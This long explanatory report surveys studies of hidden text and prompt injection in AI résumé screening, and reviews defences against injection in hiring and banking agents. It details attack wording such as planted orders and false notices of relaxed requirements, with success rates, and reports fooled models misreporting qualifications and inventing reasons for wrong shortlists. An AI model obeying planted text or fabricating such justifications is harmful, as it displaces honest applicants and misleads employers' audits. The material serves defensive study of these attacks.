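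The image-comparison detector turns each page into a picture, extracts the text from the file, and gives both to a model that can read images. The model reports any text that is in the extraction but not in the picture. This should catch a misleading font, which a rule-based detector would probably miss because the letters have a normal size and colour.

Zhang and colleagues used the rule-based detector for their main count because it takes 1.35 seconds and costs 0.01 cents per résumé, while comparing images takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents. Comparing images for the whole collection would have cost $2,680 instead of $20.

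### What the study found

The rule-based detector flagged 2,030 résumés in total, 1.19% of those from the matching product and 0.91% of those from the tracking systems. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the similar rates that the practice is widespread. That inference is reasonable, but both sets of résumés came through one company and one detector, so an error in the detector could affect both rates.

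In the tracking systems, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the trick. But the detector would also have found fewer cases if applicants had got better at hiding text.

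The number of affected résumés in hireEZ's matching product still rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, according to Kingery, who quotes a co-author, Neil Gong, on how quickly the tactic is spreading. If the share of affected résumés fell by a third over that period, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. The sevenfold rise therefore mostly reflects the growth of hireEZ's product, although it does mean more work for whoever checks the résumés.

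More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained data injection. The most common kind was a list of skills, and others were work experience, a certificate, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The study didn't check whether the applicants had these skills, so some of the hidden text may be true.

Instruction injection made up 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching product and 4.3% in the tracking systems, or about 140 résumés in all. Around 60% of these combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its task and then dictating a favourable verdict. About 28% only asked for the job. Researchers can also compute near-gibberish strings that steer a particular model, but Zhang and colleagues found none.

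Various kinds of applicants hide text in their résumés. Technology had the most flagged résumés because it had the most applicants, and its rate was close to the average. People with doctorates had the lowest rate, about 0.6%, but that figure is based on only a dozen flagged résumés. Zhang and colleagues warn employers not to use such differences to prejudge anyone.

### How accurate is the 1%?

The researchers tested both detectors by running them on the résumés from the matching product and checking samples by hand. The table covers the 62,029 résumés that both detectors could process.

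| Flagged by | Résumés | Sample checked by hand | Real injections in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| The rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| The image-comparison detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The rule-based detector flagged 793 of these résumés, including 517 that the other detector also flagged. If all 517 are real injections, along with 60% of the 276 that only the rule-based detector flagged, then about 683 of its flags are correct, a precision of 86.1%. At the same precision, roughly 1,750 of the 2,030 flags in the full collection would be real, or 0.9% of all résumés.

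That precision may not hold for résumés from other systems. The researchers checked only résumés from the matching product, and older files from elsewhere may contain more conversion errors that look like hidden text. They also left out about a quarter of the product's résumés, mostly because the image comparison timed out on long documents.

The number of injections that both detectors missed is harder to estimate. The researchers found none in the 100 unflagged résumés they checked, but the other 61,051 could still contain some. If 3% of unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The detectors could therefore have missed hidden text in up to about 3% of unflagged résumés, which would raise the true share of affected résumés to around 4%. A clean sample of 1,000 would have lowered that limit to about 0.3%, but the researchers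 would have had to compare ten times as many whole résumés with their extracted text.

The 1% that Zhang and colleagues report may not be the conservative lower bound they call it, because false flags inflate the count. The known real injections in the table total about 724, fewer than the 793 résumés that the rule-based detector flagged. But 1% would still be a lower bound if both detectors had missed another 70 injections, about one in 900 of the unflagged résumés, and a sample of 100 could easily include none of those.

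### Why general detectors fail on résumés

Zhang and colleagues also tested three existing general-purpose prompt injection detectors on 100 résumés with confirmed injections and 9,900 that neither of their own detectors had flagged.

| Detector | Injected résumés caught, out of 100 | Total résumés flagged, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | About 9,700 |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 12 |
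| PromptGuard | 5 | 11 |

DataSentinel caught most of the injections only because it flagged almost everything. The other two detectors look mainly for commands, which few injected résumés contain. If the 100 injections were typical of the matching product, only nine or ten contained a command, so catching seven may be a decent result for this kind of tool. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to these detectors because the 100 included only injections that both of the researchers' own detectors had caught.

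A detector that checks only the extracted text can't distinguish a hidden list of programming languages from a visible one, because the text is the same. Murray makes a similar point about commands. A security specialist might openly quote an injection in her résumé, and a text-only detector would flag it as though she had hidden it.

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first searches for passages that resemble a short list of typical injected commands. It then reads an image of that part of the page to check whether the words are visible. In tests on 3,402 documents, including academic papers, theses and CVs, it raised false alarms on about 0.092%. It found hidden commands in many real CVs. Almost all were instructions to recommend the candidate or do something similar, though one was a request for a story about Shrek.

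PhantomLint has a low false-alarm rate partly because it looks only for commands. It would therefore miss most of what Zhang and colleagues found. Even at that low rate, it would produce about 180 false alarms across 196,682 résumés, more than the roughly 140 résumés in which the hireEZ study found commands.

### Do hidden keywords count as prompt injection?

Hidden keywords are much older than AI screeners. Postgrad Australia quotes the Washington Post as saying that some people began using white text "decades ago" to appear in recruiters' searches on job boards. *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (Schneier, 2023) still describes the target as software that relies mainly on simple pattern matching. Zhang and colleagues found the same trick in résumés from 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, and counted it as data injection because the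 text was hidden and relevant to hiring.

Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, a proposed defence for résumé screeners, defines the problem more narrowly, counting an applicant's text as an injection only if some of it reaches the part of the prompt that holds the employer's instructions. He treats visible false claims as a matter of honesty. Hidden keywords fall between the two, since they are concealed but give no orders. His tests don't cover them, because all the text he plants, most of it hidden, tries to dictate the result. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* makes a similar distinction between hidden keywords, which affect a search ranking, and hidden instructions, which affect what a model concludes.

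That distinction is less clear when a language model reads the keywords, because hidden skills can change its conclusion too. The broad definition therefore makes sense for a résumé that a model scores today, but not for one from 2019 that only a keyword search would have read. The rate of 0.6% to 0.8% in those early years shows how common the trick was without AI screeners, so AI screening can explain at most the extra half a percentage point or so in 2024. By late 2025, data from the tracking systems showed no excess over the early rate.

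The choice of definition also affects how the public understands the study. Kingery's release says that at least 1% of résumés contained "hidden instructions designed to trick the AI system", but only about 0.07% contained instructions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in 2024 to publicity about prompt injection, but stories about chatbots obeying secret commands would explain an increase in commands better than an increase in keywords.

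### Hidden text that the applicant didn't plant

If 14% of the flags are wrong, the rule-based detector flagged about 280 résumés in the collection by mistake. Common causes were decorative text in the background colour, traces of watermarks left by conversion software, and unusual headers and footers. The image-comparison detector sometimes reported fully visible text as hidden.

Even a correct flag doesn't prove that the applicant meant to cheat. The researchers judged intent from the hidden text, without asking the applicants. Tianlong Chen, the former hireEZ scientist, told Duke that the team doesn't ascribe malicious intent, because some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text. The roughly 1,750 real cases could include people who didn't know the text was there.

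Sulat's *Your beautiful resume is being read by a robot* describes a nurse whose résumé, made with a Canva template, looked normal on screen but was read by the hiring software as a circus assistant's. The article gives no source for the story, so it is weak evidence. Leftover template text like this would hurt the applicant, and a model might recognise it as an accident. But a leftover list of plausible skills would look just like data injection.

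In *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), Max Leaming of the staffing company ManpowerGroup says that recruiters or services that send out résumés could also be adding hidden text on applicants' behalf. Recruiters have a motive, since they earn money when a candidate succeeds.

Some employers reject these applicants anyway. Natalie Park, a recruiter for the software company Commercetools, told the New York Times that she turns candidates down when she finds hidden text, which happens almost every week. An employer that rejected everyone the rule-based detector flagged would be wrong about the hidden text in roughly one case in seven, and about the applicant's intentions in some of the others.

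Barach treats a false accusation as a harm in itself. His tool gives each résumé a risk score, designed so that many weak signs alone can't push it to the top of the scale. The employer can send suspicious résumés to a person, who can also ask the applicant about them. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter who found a hidden command in a résumé, phoned the candidate, who apologised and laughed about it. A call like this takes little time and gives someone with a faulty template a chance to explain.

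### Why surveys give much higher numbers

Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a press release about a survey, reports that 41% of 1,200 US job seekers admitted using hidden text to get past AI filters, and 52% of the rest said they were considering it. Paoli's *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* (2025) reports that the share who admitted using hidden text was 65% in IT and 54% in banking or finance.

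The survey counts people and the hireEZ study counts résumés, so the figures needn't match. But if everyone applied for the same number of jobs, 41% of applicants would account for only 1% of résumés if they each hid text in about one application out of 40. This seems unlikely, because someone who has hidden text in a résumé will probably send the same file again. Missed injections can't explain the gap either, since even if the study missed them in another 3% of résumés, its figure would rise only to about 4%.

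More likely, respondents understood the question loosely. Some may have counted ordinary tailoring, such as repeating words from the job advertisement. In the same survey, 36% of job seekers said they had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in video interviews, which could include people who only blurred their background. The press release gives the number of respondents in each group but not how Greenhouse chose them. Greenhouse also sells hiring software, so it benefits if employers worry about deceptive applicants.

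Greenhouse's own records fit the lower figure. The company handles about 300 million applications a year. It estimates that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, The Star reports. This is better evidence than the survey because it comes from the résumés themselves.

The survey also found that 22% of US hiring managers had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés. That figure is compatible with only 1% of résumés containing hidden text. At that rate, a manager who receives 25 résumés has a 22% chance of getting at least one with hidden text, although the manager would still have to notice it.

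ManpowerGroup's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. The company finds hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Leaming told Dodds that the share across all the company's résumés is probably in single digits. ManpowerGroup may be counting all hidden text, including template leftovers, or it may receive more résumés from services that add such text. Counting all hidden text would explain only part of the gap, because only 2% of hireEZ's résumés failed the visual checks, even before GPT-5 filtered out the apparent accidents.

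## Does text planted in a résumé change who is shortlisted?

In tests, text planted in a résumé often changes who is shortlisted. Language models have ranked an applicant with one planted sentence above otherwise equal applicants, and have rated people as possible matches when three human reviewers had all rejected them. The effect depends on the model, what the text says and how similar the applicants are. Nobody appears to have measured it on a real employer's shortlist. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of résumés but did not test whether any of it worked on a live system.

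Applicants' own stories don't settle the question. Clubic's *Des candidats cachent des instructions dans leur CV pour piéger les IA* describes an American graduate who got one interview from 60 ordinary applications and six from 30 altered ones. The difference is large, but she may also have improved her résumé in other ways or applied for different jobs. Applicants who gained nothing from hidden text are less likely to be in the news.

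### One planted sentence among ten applicants

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rank ten invented résumés against an advertisement for an IT support specialist. They then added a sentence to one résumé and counted how many places that applicant rose. The sentence either praised the applicant or ordered the model to rank the applicant first, and neither version added a qualification. They ran each test 100 times on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, with the résumés in random order.

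In one pool, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In the other, half had ten years and half had five. The last column of the table is calculated from the size of the pool, and for the stronger applicants it assumes that the model ranked everyone by experience before the attack.

| Applicant with the planted sentence | Model | Places gained from praise | Places gained from an order | Most an applicant could gain on average |
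|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Stronger, in the mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Stronger, in the mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Weaker, in the mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Weaker, in the mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 | 7 |

An average rise of four places is close to the maximum of 4.5, because ten equal applicants have an average rank of 5.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the applicant with the planted sentence first or close to it nearly every time. With GPT-4o-mini, planted praise moved the applicant up in only 7.4% of runs, but the planted instruction did so in 59.7%.

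Baxi and colleagues' conclusion that weaker applicants can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones understates the planted order's effect on DeepSeek-V3.2. The five weaker applicants can't rank worse than eighth on average, so a gain of 6.5 places means the weaker applicant finished at about 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. Planted praise was less reliable, helping weaker applicants in only 41% of runs, but the average gain implies that they rose more than seven places when it worked.

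The benefit shrank as more applicants used the trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equally qualified applicants, it approached zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained the sentence. The benefit could shrink this way without the model resisting the trick, because ten applicants can't all come first. The decline also offers employers little protection at present. If one résumé in a hundred contains hidden text, an applicant who uses it will usually compete against few others who do, and the gain was largest under those conditions.

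### What the planted text says

Ranking ten near-identical résumés is an easy task to disturb. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, set a harder one, with 1,000 real LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 real job postings. They paired people with jobs that roughly suited them, picked 150 pairs at random, and asked each model to label the person as not a match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if the label went up. They tried four kinds of text, each in four positions in the résumé:

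- An order told the model that the applicant was a strong match.
- A hidden list repeated skills from the job posting.
- A hidden entry described a relevant job that the applicant had never held.
- A hidden notice claimed that the employer had relaxed the requirements.

The table gives success rates for six of the twelve model settings they tested, averaged over the four positions.

| Model | Order | Hidden skills | Invented job | False notice about requirements |
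|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 9.2% | 26.8% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning effort | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |

The false notice worked best in nine of the twelve settings. It changes the standard the model applies and contains little about the applicant. The hidden list of skills did worst in ten of the twelve, yet it is the most common kind of hidden text in real résumés. So most applicants who hide text may be using the method that affects a language model least, though it could still help them with older software that searches for keywords. Some of the list's apparent successes may also be luck, because a model can give the same résumé a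 better label on a second reading, and the success rate doesn't subtract such cases.

GPT-5 Mini's vulnerability depended heavily on how much it reasoned before answering. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training, which rewards helpful answers over refusals, could explain why attacks succeeded so often at minimal effort. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model was among the more resistant at high effort. An employer that reduces reasoning to save money may make its screener much easier to fool.

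The results for GPT-4o-mini also show how much the screener's task matters. A planted instruction moved an applicant up in 59.7% of the rankings that Baxi and colleagues ran, but raised the applicant's label in only 12.6% of cases here. The instructions were worded differently, and the tasks also differed in difficulty. A slight preference is enough to change someone's rank among equally qualified applicants, while a new label requires the model to judge differently whether the person fits the job.

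Mu and colleagues also asked three people with experience of software hiring to judge 61 of the pairs. All three rejected the same 19. The models rated 5.3% of those 19 as potential or strong matches without an attack, and 42.2% with one. This is the clearest evidence that planted text can promote people who plainly don't fit, but 19 pairs is a small sample. The 42.2% is also an average across every kind of attack and every model, including the most vulnerable ones.

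The models often disagreed even on résumés with no planted text. On 463 pairs, a small DeepSeek model accepted 80.3% of applicants and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 19.9%. Three models gave the same label in only 20.7% of cases. An employer's choice of model can affect an applicant's chances as much as a planted sentence.

### The applicant and the insider

Like applicants, recruiters might want to push a screener towards a decision, for example to help a friend who lacks a required qualification. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested both kinds of attacker on four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B.

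Roy and colleagues first tested whether the models noticed changes in applicants' qualifications. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, mostly by adding qualifications to a suitable applicant's résumé or removing them. When they removed three required qualifications and asked for a yes-or-no decision, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weaker applicant less often than the suitable one in only two of the 14 jobs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 12. When asked for a score out of 100 instead, every model scored the weaker applicant lower in at least 13 jobs. An employer that asks only for yes or no may therefore shortlist unqualified people even without an attack.

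In the next test, the insider is a recruiter who is allowed to ask for an assessment but not to waive a requirement. The recruiter types a request to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate, which is direct injection. An HR administrator with the authority to make exceptions could legitimately make the same request, so a screener that refused it from everyone would also be wrong.

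On 56 of the résumés, the models complied with the recruiter's request about 65% of the time when they had only the hiring rule. Compliance fell to 6% when the instructions either forbade all such changes or listed who could make them. It fell to about 1% when the application also replaced the spaces between words in the recruiter's text with a symbol, so that the model could tell that text apart from the employer's instructions.

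The permission rules worked because the application, not the recruiter, supplied the user's identity. Recruiters who simply typed that they were administrators rarely succeeded. With both measures in place, three of the four models carried out every authorised request, and GPT-OSS-120B refused every unauthorised one. Even so, Roy and colleagues say the application itself must enforce permissions for consequential actions, which would also deal with the last 1%.

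To test an attack by a job applicant, Roy and colleagues put text at the top, middle or end of a résumé. Some of it told the model to shortlist the person or to accept loosely related experience, and some claimed that an administrator had approved an exception. They report that separating the résumé from the instructions cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%.

Those two figures can't describe all four models. For four models to average 96%, each would have to comply at least 84% of the time, but only three complied frequently without protection. Nemotron-3-Ultra also kept following instructions in the résumé even with a warning and marked text. The figures probably describe one or both of MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose compliance fell sharply with those measures. For GPT-OSS-120B, a plain warning that the résumé was only evidence was enough to stop every attack in the test.

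The same protection ranged from complete to inadequate depending on the model, so an employer would have to test the model it uses. A different Nemotron model also ranked last for resistance to prompt injection in Gray Swan's tracker, which suggests Nemotron's weakness may not be specific to this experiment.

### The reasons a fooled model gives

Employers often ask a screener to explain its decisions, partly so that someone can check them later. Roy and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after an attack in 2,191 cases where it had at first decided against what the attacker wanted. The attacks reversed 93 of those decisions, and all 93 new answers contained a new fault. In one, the model had correctly recorded that an applicant lacked a qualification, but after the attack it recorded that the applicant had it. Only eight of the answers in the 2,098 cases where the decision didn't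 change had new faults.

The hiring rule helps explain the score of 93 out of 93, because it allowed the model to shortlist only people who met every mandatory requirement. To shortlist anyone else, the model would have to misreport a qualification, rely on a waiver that nobody granted or contradict itself.

The finding is a problem for an employer that uses the model's stated reasons as its audit record. After a successful attack, the record may say that the applicant meets every requirement and was shortlisted. A reviewer who reads only the record will find a plausible justification for the wrong decision. This matters most where the law entitles a rejected applicant to an explanation.

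In this test, an employer that checked the record against the résumé would have caught every reversed decision, and only eight of the 101 faulty answers came with an unchanged decision. But Roy and colleagues could spot the faults because they knew which qualifications each résumé contained. An employer would need a person, or a separate program that doesn't read the hidden text, to look for evidence of each qualification.

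Roy and colleagues also recommend recording waivers separately from findings. A shortlisted applicant may have the qualification, have an authorised exception or have fooled the model, and a bare "yes" doesn't distinguish these. They did not test whether a better record would help recruiters catch more errors.

In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) asked two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B to choose among three invented applicants for a data science job. The best had a doctorate in computational linguistics, and the worst was a business graduate who had worked as a supermarket cashier. Both versions chose the best applicant at first. After Wirth hid an instruction in the cashier's résumé, both recommended the cashier.

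The standard version generated a claim that the cashier had worked with Python, which anyone who compared the output with his résumé would notice was missing there. The reasoning version invented no skills and gave reasons a recruiter could agree with. Its output described the cashier, a native German speaker, as the best fit for a German company and the strongest applicant's research as too narrow.

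Wirth also tried a more elaborate hidden instruction, which asked for the applicant's weaknesses to be presented as strengths. The reasoning version's recommendation revealed the manipulation by stating that the applicant's basic database skills were "reframed as" something better.

Wirth concludes that reasoning can make an attack more dangerous, while Mu and colleagues found that it usually made attacks less likely to succeed. Both can be true if a reasoning model follows planted instructions less often but justifies the result more convincingly when it does. Wirth's evidence is much weaker, because he studied a few outputs from one family of models and measured no success rates. An employer could limit these misleading justifications by making the model judge each listed requirement separately, which leaves less room for an argument about fit.

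### How far the tests apply to real hiring

These experiments give the planted text directly to the model, which a real system may never do. If a system reads an image of the page, as the comparison detector in the hireEZ study did, text that a person can't see won't reach the model. Other systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and past jobs. Barach notes that invented qualifications may work better than orders against these systems, because a false job fits into a field and an order doesn't.

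The applicant pools are also unrealistic. Baxi and colleagues used one job, ten applicants and a single measure of quality, whereas a real vacancy may attract hundreds of people who differ in many ways. Larger differences between applicants should make planted text less useful on average. But a long list probably also has many similar people near the cut-off, where a small boost is enough to change who is shortlisted.

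None of the experiments with real models includes an attacker who adapts, as Roy and colleagues say directly. They all use planted text prepared in advance. An applicant can try different wordings on a public chatbot and keep the best one, so tests with fixed text may understate the danger. However, the applicant normally doesn't know which model or instructions the employer uses, and learns little from a rejection.

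Barach's benchmark includes planted text that he reworded to get past his own filter, but it provides little evidence about whether such text works. His screener is a simple program that always obeys instructions in one part of the prompt and never obeys them in another. As he acknowledges, this rule produces the 100% and 0% success rates he reports. His detection results are more useful. The only planted texts his detector missed were in plain view, where a recruiter could read them, so applicants who reword an instruction to avoid a filter still have to hide it or risk embarrassment.

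Several of the tested models are old, and the best new ones resist injection far better. However, employers may not use the best models to screen résumés. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, write that leading models can spot injections in résumés but are too slow and expensive for high-volume recruitment. They were discussing detection, but the same limits would apply to screening. Results from small, cheap models may therefore be more relevant than the models' age suggests.

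None of these experiments studied recruiters, some of whom doubt that planted text achieves much. In People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, Nathalia Aryani, an HR director at a property company, says that recruiters often review applications in batches and may stop once they have enough good ones. Planted text wouldn't help if recruiters read applications in order of arrival, but if they start at the top of an AI's ranking, stopping early makes a high place more valuable.

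Recruiters may also follow the AI's advice. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the applicants it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose applicants from each group at equal rates. The experiment did not involve planted text, but it gives little reason to expect that a human reviewer will correct a manipulated recommendation.

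An interview is a better safeguard when planted text helps an applicant who can't do the job. Wirth's cashier would probably not have got through a conversation about machine learning. Interviews help much less when the applicants are similar, because the person shortlisted through planted text is as good as the one who missed out.

### Who loses

Planted text mainly harms the applicants who miss out because of it. A ranking has a fixed number of places, so when one applicant moves up, another moves down. Baxi and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but the table shows how large it would be with ten equal applicants and a model that always ranks those with planted text above those without.

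| Applicants with planted text | Average gain for each of them | Average loss for each honest applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 places | 0.5 places |
| 3 | 3.5 places | 1.5 places |
| 5 | 2.5 places | 2.5 places |
| 8 | 1 place | 4 places |
| 10 | 0 | No honest applicants left |

Even if applicants lose only half a place on average, one of them can lose an interview. If the employer interviews the top three and one person jumps to first place from below the cut-off, the applicant who was third loses the interview and will almost certainly never learn why. Others may drop a place, but this doesn't change whether they are interviewed.

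The table also shows why the practice could spread. The more applicants plant text, the worse the honest ones do, which gives them more reason to do the same, although nobody gains once all ten have done so. Baxi and colleagues warn of such an arms race and add that it may hurt people with less access to coaching or AI tools.

Planted text can also harm particular people directly. In Wirth's experiment, it told the model to portray the other applicants badly, and the model's argument against the strongest one could have cost her the job. Roy and colleagues tested several insider requests, including one to reject an applicant who met every requirement. An insider with a grudge or a prejudice could make such a request, and the screener might supply a respectable-sounding reason for the rejection.

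Defences can also hurt honest applicants. Mu and colleagues tried adding an instruction to reject anyone who was trying to cheat, and separately trained a model to notice foreign instructions. On résumés with nothing planted in them, acceptance fell from 46.2% to 33.7% with the added instruction, to 35.9% with the training and to 26.8% with both. The combination stopped the most attacks but cut acceptance of honest applicants by about 42%. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found, an employer with 1,000 applicants would expect about ten résumés with hidden text. If Mu and colleagues' acceptance rates held, the combined defence would turn away roughly 190 more honest applicants to guard against those ten.

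## Can filters and model training stop the attacks?

Filters and training make an injection less likely to work, but no defence that depends on a model's judgement appears to have held against a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although their developers had usually reported failure rates near zero.

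Banks and employers use these defences anyway because they can add them without rebuilding the application. A classifier can check text before the model reads it, the application can mark the text or repeat the user's request, and the model's maker can train it to resist attacks.

### Classifiers that screen incoming text

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, and it is usually much smaller than the assistant it protects. Used as a guardrail, it works like this:

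1. The assistant calls a tool and gets back some text, such as a list of payments.
2. The application gives the text to the classifier, which scores how much it resembles an injection.
3. If the score is above a threshold that the developer chose, the application removes the text or stops the task. Otherwise the text enters the assistant's context.

The makers train the classifier on ordinary prompts and known attacks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent text.

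*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on simulated tasks that included AgentDojo's banking suite. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks. But even when nobody was attacking, PIGuard and a similar classifier from ProtectAI cut the share of tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed text the agents needed.

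Yang and colleagues measured false alarms in financial work. They ran three guardrail models on FinVault's 856 attacks and on 107 honest requests.

| Guardrail | Attacks flagged | Honest requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged honest requests more often than attacks in this test. Yang and colleagues consider Llama Guard 4 the most practical of the three, but its false alarms would overwhelm a bank. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, then out of 100,000 requests it would catch 61 of the 100 attacks and flag nearly 30,000 honest requests. The test is a little unfair because Llama Guard is mainly meant to catch harmful content, not improper loan applications.

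Zhang and colleagues think general detectors do poorly on résumés partly because a few injected words are hard to detect in a long, otherwise ordinary document.

A classifier also can't tell how much the user has left to the outside text. Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests into three groups:

- Some requests name the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one the user types in.
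- Some name the action but leave details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file.
- Some leave the action itself to outside text, such as doing everything on a to-do list.

They then adapted their attacks to PIGuard, a filter protecting an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. The attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time in the first group and 54.2% in the third, where the assistant has the most freedom and the filter is weakest. A payroll clerk who asks an assistant to work through the open tickets is making a request of the third kind. An attacker's entry in a to-do list like this doesn't have to look different from the real ones, because those are instructions too.

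### Marking untrusted text and repeating the request

Spotlighting means showing the model which text is untrusted. In the simplest version, the application puts markers around each tool result and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Another version puts a symbol between all the words, so that the whole text is marked. A third encodes the whole text, and the model has to decode it. Encoding needs a capable model, and the attacker's message is still there after decoding.

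Prompt sandwiching means repeating the user's request after each tool result. The model then reads the real task last, which helps if the injection works by distracting it.

Both methods require little extra computation because they only add some text to the context. But when Alizadeh and colleagues tried them on GPT-4o with banking tasks, the agent completed fewer tasks even without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues had found that some defences increased the number of completed tasks, so a bank would have to measure the effect in its own application. Neither method fully prevented data leaks across Alizadeh and colleagues' 48 tasks.

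Spotlighting fails because marking text shows the model where it came from but doesn't stop the model from acting on it. Roy and colleagues saw this with résumés, where marking the text helped some models much more than others. Repeating the user's request fails when the injected text presents the attacker's goal as a required step in the user's task, because the model can then carry out both without any apparent conflict.

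### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI researchers introduced the name "instruction hierarchy" in 2024 for the ranking of roles that model makers train into their models. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a rule. The order of authority is the model maker's system message, the application developer, the user, and finally text from tools. Let Cᵢ be the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of the source in place i, and let B₀ be all possible answers. Then, going down the order:

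Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The model follows instructions from a lower-priority source only as far as higher-priority ones allow. If a bank's developer forbids the assistant to reveal its fraud limits and a customer asks for them, the instructions conflict, so the model ignores the customer's request. It can still comply if the customer asks for a reply in French.

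Read literally, the rule would allow some injected instructions. For example, an instruction in a payment reference to end the answer with a link may not conflict with anything the developer or the customer wrote. In practice, the training in *IH-Challenge* also made the model better at ignoring instructions in tool results, which goes beyond what the rule requires. In principle, a developer can make the rule cover these cases by stating that records never contain instructions, but that wouldn't stop data injection.

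The training has four steps:

1. The researchers prepare a task with a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and leave a space for a lower-priority message.
2. Another model, acting as the attacker, tries out messages on the model in training and puts its best one in the space.
3. The model in training answers, and a short program checks whether the answer obeyed the high-priority instruction.
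4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass.

In some tasks the password isn't secret, and a refusal counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the model could score well by refusing anything that mentions a password.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way. Its average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the trained model still failed about one time in eight. The side effects were small. Its scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, its win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday work fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' preferences fell slightly.

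### Training against an automated attacker

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Training on a fixed set of attacks works poorly, because the model can learn to recognise those examples and remain vulnerable to new ones.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker along with the models it attacks. The attacker may change only a single tool result or a few unprotected files, roughly what an outsider could do. It is rewarded when its attack works, and the defending model is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so refusing everything doesn't earn the reward. As each side improves, the other has to find better methods. The run used about as much computing power as the later training stages of OpenAI's main models, and the researchers call it the largest documented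 safety training run.

OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. In an exercise kept out of training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against it. Across sets of harder attacks and unfamiliar settings, GPT-5.6 resisted from over half to 89% of attacks. It also resisted every attack that people recorded in a 2025 competition. The biggest gain was against direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, a form of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

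The under-4% figure is an average per attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying would probably have a higher chance of success, as Gray Swan's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest.

Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over a conversation. Both matter for banking and HR applications. For example, expense systems read receipts every day, and GPT-Red produced an image of a forged coffee-shop receipt that contained an outside web address.

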